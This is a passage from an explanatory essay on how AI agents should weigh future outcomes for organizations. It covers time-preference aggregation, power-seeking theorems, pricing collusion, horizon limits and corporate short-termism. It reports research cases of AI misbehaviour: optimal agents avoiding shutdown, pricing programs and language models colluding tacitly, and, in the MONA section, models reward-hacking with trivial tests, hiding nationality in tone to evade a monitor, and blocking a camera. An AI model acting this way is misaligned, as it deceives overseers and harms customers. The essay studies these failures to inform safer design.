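A group that wants to avoid both reversals and shifting weights can relax the requirement of unanimity. Hayashi and Lombardi propose that the group should have to follow its members only when a plan is better for every member at every member's discount rate. The group would then have to follow Constantine and Patience only if each of them gained from the plan at both his discount rate and hers.

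With this weaker requirement, a group can use one constant rate and still give equal weight to what each member wants, but the rate must be one that some member holds. If the rule for choosing the rate treats members alike and does not jump when someone's view changes slightly, it must always pick the rate at the same position in the ranking of members' rates, such as the lowest, the highest or the median. If five directors prefer 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 12%, the agent could use the median of 4% but not the mean of 5.2%, which no director prefers.

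The median also discourages exaggeration. A director who wanted 4% could bring an average down from 5.2% by claiming to want 0%, but a false claim could only move the median away from 4%. Hayashi and Lombardi cite research showing that under some assumptions, a majority vote on the rate itself gives no group of members a reason to misstate their preferences. So three directors whose votes on plans would cycle without producing a winner might settle the matter by voting on a rate.

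The rule sometimes blocks a deal that everyone wants. Suppose the patient partner would like to lend the impatient one 100 for ten years at 4%, and arranging the loan costs 1. Both gain if each judges the loan by their own rate, 1% for the patient partner and 7% for the impatient one. An agent using a single rate of 4% would refuse, because at that rate the loan is worth nothing to either partner and arranging it still costs 1. This seems a minor drawback for most organizations, because partners who want such a loan can usually arrange it themselves.

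Hayashi and Lombardi justify the weaker requirement by arguing that patience depends partly on upbringing and circumstances, for which no one is fully responsible. The argument is stronger for a public body than for a company. A poor citizen's impatience may reflect a hardship that the state ought to relieve, but a fund manager who wants cash by December has usually chosen that position.

### An agent that puts off work

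An agent can have this problem even with a single principal, if it pursues several objectives with different discount factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives an example from everyday life. Each day an agent either works or plays. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its pleasure is mostly about today. Work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan under both objectives and adds the results:

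| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work, so the agent plays today. Tomorrow the same table applies, so it plays again, intending to start work the day after. It never starts, and it ends up following the worst of the four plans. The agent keeps postponing work without any bad motive, unlike the plant manager who postponed a repair every quarter to protect a bonus.

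Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that each principal (or objective) is consistent over time and follows the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and he requires the same of the agent. Every principal must also have some influence on the agent, and the agent must be indifferent between two plans whenever all its principals are. This last condition is weaker than Jackson and Yariv's unanimity. Even so, no agent can meet all the conditions if its principals' discount factors differ and its rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on its present situation and action.

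The proof uses pairs of plans between which one principal is indifferent and the other is not. When the first principal is indifferent, the agent's choice depends only on the second, so the agent must discount as the second does. By the same argument, when the second principal is indifferent, the agent must discount as the first does. Since the agent has only one discount factor, the two principals must have the same one.

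An agent can escape by remembering how long it has been running. It doesn't need a full history, which would quickly become unmanageable. Pitis shows that one stored number per objective is enough. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by

γ_i / γ

where γ_i is the discount factor of that objective and γ is the agent's own combined discount factor. It then weights each objective by its stored number.

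Suppose the combined factor is 0.9. After one day of play, the number for work is still 1, but the number for play has fallen to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Another day of play would now add 0.28, while putting off work for a day would subtract 0.3, so the agent starts work. The stored numbers are Millner and Heal's changing weights in a form that a program can use.

Many systems avoid the inconsistency only by ignoring the differences in time preference that cause it. Pitis notes that researchers who merge several tasks into one have assumed, without justification, that the tasks have equal discount factors. He argues that, for practical purposes, his theorem also applies to agents that choose partly at random, as language models do. A language model agent that starts each session without a record of the last one would apply the original weights each time, and could put off the same repair indefinitely.

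### When the board or the government changes

All of this assumes that the agent goes on serving the same people. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that discovers an oil field big enough to last for generations. Some citizens want to use the oil quickly and others want to save it, and each generation decides how much to extract during its lifetime. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, since past and future citizens have no vote. They offer this as a prediction, not a recommendation. Companies and ministries are usually more like the oil country than the twins, because shareholders sell, directors retire and governments lose elections.

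A perfectly consistent agent must rank tomorrow's options tomorrow exactly as it ranks them today, and today's ranking reflects the wishes of today's principals. If new principals want something else, the agent cannot follow them without breaking its plan. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period and regards it as a strong argument against relying on consistency over long horizons.

Suppose a company sets up an agent in 2026 to serve two groups of directors with equal weight, one discounting at 1% a year and the other at 7%. By 2036 all of them have left, and every member of the new board discounts at 5%. Someone proposes an upgrade that costs 1 million and saves 1.5 million ten years later. The new board values the saving at 0.92 million, so it would reject the upgrade. The agent still uses the original directors' preferences, but now gives 64% of the weight to the group that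 discounts at 1% and 36% to the other. It values the saving at 1.14 million, so it would go ahead.

Including the later boards from the start doesn't help much. Suppose a single plan treats every future decision-maker as a principal and gives each a positive weight. If there are infinitely many of them and their utilities are bounded, the weights have to shrink towards zero. Pitis points out that a finite number of early decision-makers will then determine the result, because all the later ones together have too little weight to change it.

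He suggests two compromises. Under the simpler one, the agent commits for a fixed number of steps and then resets its stored numbers to 1. This gives the first decision-maker most of what she wants, because she cares little about the distant future. In the example, playing once and then working for 30 days is better for her than working every day, whatever happens afterwards. The drawback is that the agent plays again each time it resets.

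The other compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, lets the influence of earlier decision-makers fade gradually. At every step, the agent updates the stored number y for each objective as follows:

new y = η × (old y × γ_i / γ) + (1 − η) × w

Here w is the weight that the present decision-makers give the objective, and η (eta, unrelated to the η in the Ramsey rule) is a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows the first decision-makers forever if η is 1, and only the present ones if it is 0.

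Pitis tried this on a version of the example in which preferences shift over the first ten steps, from wanting to play all the time to wanting to play once every ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
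| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, and the agent still eventually does what later decision-makers want. This is one small example, but it works for a general reason. People who discount the future lose little by giving up control of the distant part of it.

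Like the discount factor in training, η applies per step. At 0.98, the founders' influence halves about every 34 steps, even before the objectives' own discount factors are applied. Those 34 steps could take a month or a generation, depending on how long each step is.

Historical discounting suits gradual changes of principal better than sudden ones. A new board or government has full authority as soon as it takes office, but with η at 0.9 a year, its predecessors' wishes would still have about a third of their original influence ten years later. The agent should reset instead, ideally at a review date written into its instructions. Gradual fading makes more sense for shareholders. If a tenth of a company's shares pass to new owners each year, about 35% are still in the original hands after ten years, so an η of 0.9 would roughly match the change in ownership.

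Pitis does not settle what the agent's combined discount factor should be. It could be the highest of the objectives' factors or the value that keeps the weights adding up to 1, but he calls the choice "a normative question" and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. The combined factor makes no difference as long as the agent only compares plans that start from the same point, because it scales every weight equally.

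Under historical discounting, the agent adds old weights to new ones, so the combined discount factor can determine whether the original decision-makers ever lose control. Suppose they cared about both work and play, and their successors care only about play. With a combined factor of 0.9, the old weight on work fades away. With a combined factor of 0.5, it grows by 80% a step before the fading factor η is applied, so if η is above about 0.56, it would eventually outweigh everything the successors want.

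The question still appears to be open, and economists are still looking for consistent ways to serve a group of people with different time preferences. Yves Sprumont, for example, published a paper in 2025 with two methods that respect unanimity when dividing resources over time. It is one of many papers that cite Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018). Until economists agree on an answer, an organization that wants its agent to combine several people's time preferences has to decide who those people are, what weights they start with and when those weights expire. For most organizations, it would be simpler to have the members vote on a single rate, let the agent apply it, and vote again when the membership changes.

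## The view that the agent should be kept to a short horizon

Defenders of this view want the agent to work only toward results that arrive soon and to leave long-term thinking to people. Their reason is safety, so they can hold the view whether the agent serves shareholders, a ministry or a family firm. An agent that pursues results over a long period can use its early actions to change what happens later, including how people measure its work and whether they can stop it. If the plant agent is scored on the year's profit, it might gain by moving a wear sensor in January so that nobody halts production in October. If it were scored only on today's profit, its goal would still be profit, but it would gain nothing by moving the sensor.

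### Why patient agents keep their options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how an agent's discount factor γ affects its interest in keeping options open. They considered agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They defined the power an agent has in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have:

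POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a simple example in which an agent can either eat candy, and then keep eating it forever, or wait. If it waits, it can choose chocolate or a hug on the next step and then keeps that choice forever. Each of the four states has a random reward between 0 and 1.

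An agent with γ near 0 looks only at the next state. Candy and waiting are equally likely to have the higher reward, so waiting is best for half of all possible goals. An agent with γ near 1 cares almost entirely about where it ends up. It must wait to reach two of the three final states, so waiting is best for two-thirds of goals. For values of γ in between, waiting is best for a share of goals equal to (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, because the average reward for waiting is 1/2 and the better of chocolate and a hug averages 2/3.

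The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose that candy stands for shutdown, and that 99 final states lie behind waiting instead of two:

| Discount factor γ | Goals for which waiting is best, with 2 final states behind it | With 99 final states behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 94% |
| Near 1 | 67% | 99% |

Turner and colleagues' main theorem applies in the limit as γ approaches 1 and does not assume that rewards are random. Any goal can be turned into others by rearranging which states get which rewards. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set plus other outcomes, the larger set is better under at least as many of these rearranged goals as the smaller set is. Shutdown is a single final state, so agents that maximize their average reward will tend to avoid it.

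A shorter horizon weakens this tendency without removing it. In some environments, one action offers all the options another does and more. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that the action with more options then tends to be best at every γ between 0 and 1. The tendency disappears only at 0, as in the table. A short-sighted agent can also seek short-lived power. Turner imagines two roommates, one of whom chooses today's ice cream shop while the other chooses where they will live next year. With γ near 0, the first roommate has more power. Similarly, a trading agent that cares only about today would still gain from a higher trading limit this morning.

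### What the theorem does not show about trained models

The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a finite, fully observable world. Turner and colleagues point out that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem also gives equal weight to every rearranged goal, whereas developers try to choose good ones.

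In May 2023 Turner added a note to his informal account calling the account "practically irrelevant to alignment", though he still thought its narrow technical claims were correct. He objected to its view that training produces an agent that pursues the reward function itself. Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which considers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random.

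Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound theorem showing that power is useful to an agent would not show that the agent will pursue it whatever else it must sacrifice. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, since one often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

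An agent that schedules repairs at one plant is very different from that. The theorem gives a reason to expect that more patient agents will tend to keep their options open, but it doesn't measure how strong this tendency is in a trained model. On its own, the theorem is a weak reason to shorten the plant agent's horizon.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Simulated markets provide more direct evidence. Suppose two shops sell similar goods. Each earns 10 a week if they compete and 16 if both keep prices high. A shop that undercuts the other earns 20 for one week, after which both compete permanently. With a weekly discount factor γ, keeping prices high is worth 16/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 20 + 10γ/(1 − γ). The two are equal when γ is 0.4. If both shops are more patient than that, high prices can last without any agreement or message between them, which economists call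 tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of what each action seems to be worth in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + γ × best value in the next situation)

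The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old. With γ at 0, the table would record only immediate profit.

In the main version, two programs set prices for two competing products. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered only the previous round's prices. Nobody told the programs to collude or gave them information about the market, and they could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and generally stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

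The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). With γ at 0.95, the programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next round, and prices usually recovered after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

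That punishment deters a program only if the program gives weight to profits in later rounds. In the most closely examined version, lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from about 85% to 16%, and rounding in the list of prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of the remaining gain. Adding competitors while keeping γ at 0.95 reduced the gain less, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

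When γ was below 0.35, the gain rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because γ also affects how fast the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the way programs learn affects their prices even when they give future profits no weight. Programs that also worked out what their other options would have earned priced competitively, but programs that learned only from the price they had actually charged ended up with markedly different prices. So impatience removes the strategic reason for high prices, but a program that learns badly may still charge them.

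Stopping collusion this way would also take extreme impatience. A company that discounts at 12% a year and changes its prices daily has a daily discount factor of 0.9997. With a daily factor of 0.35, profit three days away gets 4% of its full weight. An agent that short-sighted might stop colluding, but it would also overcharge loyal customers, who would then leave the next month.

### Language models as pricing agents

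At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years of daily prices. Language models don't need that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a substantial difference. The paper traced part of the effect to concern about starting a price war in later rounds.

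A company using such a model usually has no γ to lower. It can ask the model for this week's profit instead of long-run profit. But changing the wording can affect several things about the model's behaviour at once, so the results on wording don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines agents that differ in patience. In its model, the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting, which makes high prices harder to sustain. In the two-shop example, a shop with a discount factor of 0.3 would undercut even if its rival's was 0.95, so one short-sighted agent could be enough to restore competition.

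With the shorter horizon, the shop's owners would earn 10 a week instead of 16, and customers would gain. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note, so it may not settle which horizon to use. An owner who wants the most profit will choose the longer one, so the case for the shorter one depends on giving weight to people outside the company.

### When the agent's forecasts are poor

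A short horizon can benefit the owners themselves if the agent doesn't understand its surroundings well. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent planning with a model estimated from data can get better results by using a shorter horizon than the one that really matters.

The agent's forecast errors grow as it looks further ahead. If demand for the plant's product grows by 2% a year and the agent's model has it growing by 5%, the forecast is 3% too high after one year and 34% too high after ten. A longer horizon also gives the agent more plans to choose between, and it will tend to choose one whose value it overestimates. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good and the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 million. The plan that looks best will then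 look about 2.5 million better than it is, on average. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the planning horizon much as statisticians treat a model's complexity, which they keep low when they have little data.

Ignoring later effects also causes errors, so the best horizon balances the two kinds and should lengthen as the agent collects more data. Researchers are still working on how to find that balance. The early mathematical bounds are loose and leave out the structure of the particular problem, which affects how far ahead the agent should plan. A medium horizon can even be worse than a very short one, as in Samiei and colleagues' example of a gain followed by an equal loss.

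This argument has nothing to do with whose interests count, and it applies poorly to the plant repair. An agent that stops planning at year five because its later forecasts are unreliable in effect forecasts no loss in year ten. If an engineer expects a loss of 2 million, give or take a million, her estimate is the better forecast. The agent would do better to use it and adjust it for risk once.

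### Training an agent one step at a time

The most developed version of this view separates the agent's horizon from the overseer's. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for

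reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who may be a person or another program, gives it without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to take a costly first step toward a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see why the step is useful.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues were worried about hacks that take several steps, where the early steps look harmless but set up a later reward. They tested the method in three environments.

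In the first, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. It scored high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to a lower score but better code.

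In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In this data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. Switching the nationalities sharply reduced the model's performance. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the nationalities made no real difference to its performance.

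The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost a hundredth of a point per step. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in, but an agent could get both blocks in by first using one to block the camera's view. The researchers varied the agent's horizon directly here. With good approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time did the job as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

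These results are good evidence that the horizon can cause such behaviour, because both methods used the same rewards in the two language-model environments. But the tasks were small, with two steps each, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would increase the reward.

### What the method does not prevent

MONA gives an agent no reason to set up a later trick, but it doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that simply listed the expected answers. The overseer therefore has to keep each step small enough that it can be judged and can't do unacceptable harm. That is difficult in a business, where an agent can sign a ten-year supply contract in a single step.

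The agent also has a reason to influence the approval itself. If the plant agent explains its own proposals, it can learn to describe repairs in whatever way wins approval. A model may also have acquired goals elsewhere in training that lead it to plan ahead anyway.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a fixed copy of a model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. They describe a range of possible overseers, the most cautious of which approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the job personally. Others predict how useful a step will be to the agent, ask a prediction market, or run a simulation. The more the approval depends on what actually happens, the higher the agent's score is likely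 to be, but the less people can count on understanding its plans.

An agent limited to actions that people can understand will also miss some good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They recommended closer monitoring instead for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA mainly for much more capable systems.

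### The work that nobody scores

The everyday drawback of a short horizon is that the agent neglects later consequences. If the plant agent's reward is today's profit and nobody adds approval for maintenance, it will keep putting off the repair, as it would under a quarterly target. It will also pay suppliers late, because that saves interest now and the suppliers won't raise their prices until next year. Research will be neglected most, since it costs money from the first day and even a careful overseer can only guess at its benefits.

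An organization can fix this by scoring such work, but that takes people's time. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and an overseer spends one minute approving each, the approvals take about 33 hours, or more than four people's working days. Most organizations would rather review a sample and train a program to imitate the reviewers. The program would keep applying those reviewers' time preferences after they left, perhaps without anyone knowing what those preferences were.

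A sensible compromise is to let the agent act alone when an action's effects will appear within its horizon, and to refer other decisions to a person. For example, the agent can decide in what order to service the pumps this week, but a person should decide on a repair whose benefits will take ten years to appear.

### The overseer's time preference

The overseer of a short-horizon agent needs a discount rate. Suppose she approves a repair by crediting the agent with the present value of the loss it prevents. At 3% the credit is more than the repair costs, so the agent carries it out. At 12% the credit is less, so the agent leaves the machine alone, even though its own horizon is the same.

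If the overseer is the plant manager with the quarterly bonus, he may add nothing for long-term effects. The agent would then behave just as he does, even though the board had adopted a ten-year plan and a 5% discount rate. A short horizon prevents the agent from scheming against its overseers but does not protect the board from an overseer whose interests differ from its own.

A change of overseer can also waste money. Suppose the repair has two stages, costing 300,000 this quarter and 700,000 next quarter. An overseer who discounts at 3% approves the first stage. Her successor discounts at 12% and values the avoided loss at about 660,000, so he refuses the second stage, and the company has spent 300,000 on an unfinished repair. An agent with a long horizon and a fixed rate would have either completed both stages or not started.

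Keeping the agent to a short horizon therefore moves the choice of time preference to the overseer. She could use a market interest rate, the board's rate, a social discount rate or one the members have voted for, and the arguments for and against each are the same as when the agent applied it. The advantage is that a board can question an overseer about her reasons and replace her, but this helps only if the board tells her which rate to use and occasionally checks her approvals against it. Otherwise she will decide whether to repair the plant based on her own patience or her bonus.

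## Whether an organization's past decisions show its real time preference

If nobody tells an agent which discount rate to use, it could try to infer one from the organization's budgets, targets and past project decisions, all of which put some weight on later results. Suppose the plant's managers have approved every repair that returned more than 20% a year and refused the rest. An agent might conclude that the company discounts at 20%. It would then value the loss of 2 million in year ten at about 320,000 today and decline the 1 million repair.

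That conclusion is right only if the managers refused those repairs because the benefits came late. They may instead have been protecting a bonus or may have distrusted the engineers' forecasts. Economists have argued for decades about how common short-termism is. Short-termism means giving up later value for early gains that are worth less by the standard of the people the decision should serve.

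### A company that discounts at 5% and demands 20%

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed how managers can become short-sighted even when investors are fully rational. In Stein's model, investors see each year's earnings but not the firm's lasting earning power, so they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that outsiders can't identify in the accounts. Stein's examples of such investments are extra attention to clients and low prices to win market share, and maintenance is often another.

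The managers sell a fraction s of their shares each year and keep the rest. Investors treat a fraction a of any rise in earnings as permanent. Suppose the company's discount rate r is 5%, s is 5% and a is 10%. Skipping an investment of £1 adds £1 to this year's earnings, which the company pays out. Investors now expect an extra 10p every year, worth £2 at 5%, and the managers collect that £2 on the twentieth of their shares that they sell. They miss next year's return only on the shares they keep. They will therefore skip the investment unless it returns at least

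(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s × a/r) − 1

which comes to 21.6%. Illustrative values show how fast this grows:

| Shares the managers sell each year | Return they demand if investors treat 10% of a rise in earnings as permanent | Return they demand if investors treat 50% as permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 21.6% | 65.8% |
| 10% | 40% | 133% |

Investors know that managers pad earnings, so they subtract the padding they expect. They would subtract the same amount if a manager stopped padding, and the share price would fall. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

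An agent that studied this company's decisions would estimate its discount rate at 21.6%, although everyone in the model discounts at 5%. (Hellwig's model, described earlier, produces short-sighted decisions from mispriced shares alone.)

The bias also varies with how visible the spending is. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, began funding small technology firms in 1980, and at first their losses did not reduce its reported profit. A 1985 change in accounting standards required it to count them. According to Stein, its investment in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. This is only one company, and other things may have changed, but an agent reading its budgets could easily have concluded that the company had become less patient when it was responding to the accounting change.

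### What finance executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at public companies, and interviewed 20 more. They asked what each executive's company might do if it looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. Of the roughly 300 public-company executives who answered, 80% said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value, and only 8% said it would alter accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions.

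Another question is more useful for inferring time preference. A company whose capital costs 12% finds a project that returns 16% with the same risk as the rest of its business. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents:

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average chance that the company goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
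| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is worth doing in every row. Some companies might refuse it in the top row because they demand a return above 16%, but Graham and colleagues point out that this can't explain the drop from 80% to 59%, since only the company's distance from the forecast has changed.

An agent could apply the same test to its own company's records. If managers refused repairs returning 10% when the quarter was tight but approved them when it was comfortable, the refusals are weak evidence of how patient the owners are. The test wouldn't remove all of the bias, because the managers in Stein's model skip good investments every year, even with no target to meet.

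The survey's low response rate (about 10%) and hypothetical questions weaken its evidence. Executives at private companies were at least as willing to make these cuts (86% would reduce discretionary spending and 59% would delay a project), so the stock market can't be the only cause. Private companies gave more weight to their loan conditions, which may partly explain their willingness.

Most executives also thought they were doing the right thing. They expected investors to overreact to a missed forecast, so they considered a small sacrifice better than missing it. If they were right about investors, some of these cuts benefited shareholders who were about to sell.

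### What companies actually did

Evidence from financial accounts avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared companies that just met Wall Street's profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. According to an article about the work on the economics website VoxEU, large American companies from 1982 to 2010 reported profits just above the forecast more often than chance would produce, and just below it less often.

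The companies that just met forecasts had slower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards. Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of “short-termism” to U.S. economic growth*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that research spending grew 2.5% more slowly at these companies, though the effect faded with time. Chief executives who missed a forecast lost about 7% of their total pay. Companies were not split randomly into the two groups, because managers partly choose which side of the forecast they land on. The study was designed to detect that choice, but companies that found it easy to cut research may differ in other ways.

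Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen addressed this problem in 2017 by using the dates when chief executives' shares vest, which frees the executives to sell them. Companies usually set those dates years ahead, so this quarter's investment opportunities are unlikely to have influenced them. Spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested. This helps resolve a disagreement between Stein and the economist Michael Jensen, who thought managers would be less short-sighted if they held more stock. Both can be right, because in Stein's formula a manager who owns shares but can't sell them demands a return of only 5%.

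A larger difference appears between public and private companies. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist matched similar American companies of each kind, assuming that private ones with few owners face less short-term pressure. The data on private companies consist of about 300,000 yearly observations between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. The private companies invested nearly 10% of their assets a year and the public ones 4%, according to the NYU Stern business school's summary of the working paper. They also responded 3.4 times as strongly as public companies to changes in investment opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if investor pressure caused it.

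But companies choose whether to list their shares, and matching can't remove every difference behind that choice. Naomi Feldman and colleagues later found in American tax returns that public companies invested more than private ones, mainly because they spent more on research. The comparison between public and private companies is therefore weaker evidence than the vesting dates, despite its larger numbers.

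Researchers also disagree about what managers do to reach a target. In *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, Shore (2023) used mergers between brokerage firms, which change the mix of analysts covering a company for reasons unrelated to its business. He found that when forecasts moved, earnings moved one for one. Most of the response came from accruals, which are accounting entries that shift income between periods without moving cash. The executives in the 2005 survey said they preferred real cuts to accounting adjustments, but they answered soon after the Enron scandal and may not have wanted to admit to adjusting their accounts. If managers reach targets mainly through accruals, a company's investment record is less distorted than the survey suggests.

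Public bodies leave misleading records for other reasons. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that American federal agencies spent about five times as much on procurement in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. The agencies were mostly trying to spend money before they lost it, but an agent might mistake this for extreme impatience.

### Why hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

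Instead of studying past decisions, an agent might look up the company's hurdle rate, the minimum return it requires on investments. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of large American companies in the early 1990s and found an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation, well above what shareholders had historically earned. An agent using that rate would decline the plant repair.

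Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber more recently collected the rates that managers mention on conference calls with investors. They found that when a company's cost of capital changes, its hurdle rate moves much less, so the gap between them widened as capital became cheaper over the past few decades. A company that set its hurdle rate at 12% when capital cost 9%, and left it there when capital cost 6%, now turns down many more worthwhile projects, even though its owners have not become less patient.

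A high hurdle rate could reflect short-termism, but it could also reflect any of several sensible practices, such as correcting for optimistic forecasts. Suppose a company's capital costs 5% and its projects usually deliver 60% of the benefits their sponsors promise. For a benefit due in ten years, discounting the promised figure at 10.5% gives the same present value as discounting the realistic figure at 5%. For a benefit due in one year, the equivalent rate is 75%, so a single hurdle rate corrects badly for optimism. An agent that applies the 10.5% rate to its own unbiased forecast will undervalue the benefit, because that forecast has no optimism to correct.

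The agent should therefore find out why the rate is high before using it:

| Reason for the high hurdle rate | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Sponsors' forecasts are too optimistic | Correct the forecasts using past errors, and discount at the cost of capital |
| Too few engineers or managers for every good project | Charge each project for the scarce staff time it uses |
| The company could wait and learn more first | Compare doing the project now with doing it later |
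| The project is riskier than the rest of the business | Adjust for risk once, for that project only |
| Managers want to protect this quarter's earnings | Ignore the hurdle rate and ask the board for its own |

Market power is another possible reason. A company with few competitors can pass up projects that would earn only slightly more than its cost of capital. In a competitive market, rivals would take those projects.

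Few companies write these reasons down, but the agent can test some of them, for example by comparing old forecasts with results. If sponsors' forecasts were accurate and engineers were available, short-termism becomes a more likely explanation.

### The case that companies are patient enough

The sceptics' best argument is that American companies' profits have stayed high despite decades of alleged short-termism. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, notes that critics have made this accusation since around 1980. If companies had underinvested for that long, their profits should have fallen by now. Investors also put large sums into young companies that lose money for years. And if established companies were neglecting good projects, private equity funds could buy them, make the investments and profit.

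Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that some companies are short-sighted but doubts that short-sightedness caused by the stock market does much damage to the whole economy. He notes that research spending in the United States has risen. Spending on plant and equipment has weakened, but it has also weakened in countries where stock markets have less influence over companies. Shareholders can also invest the money that companies return to them in younger firms.

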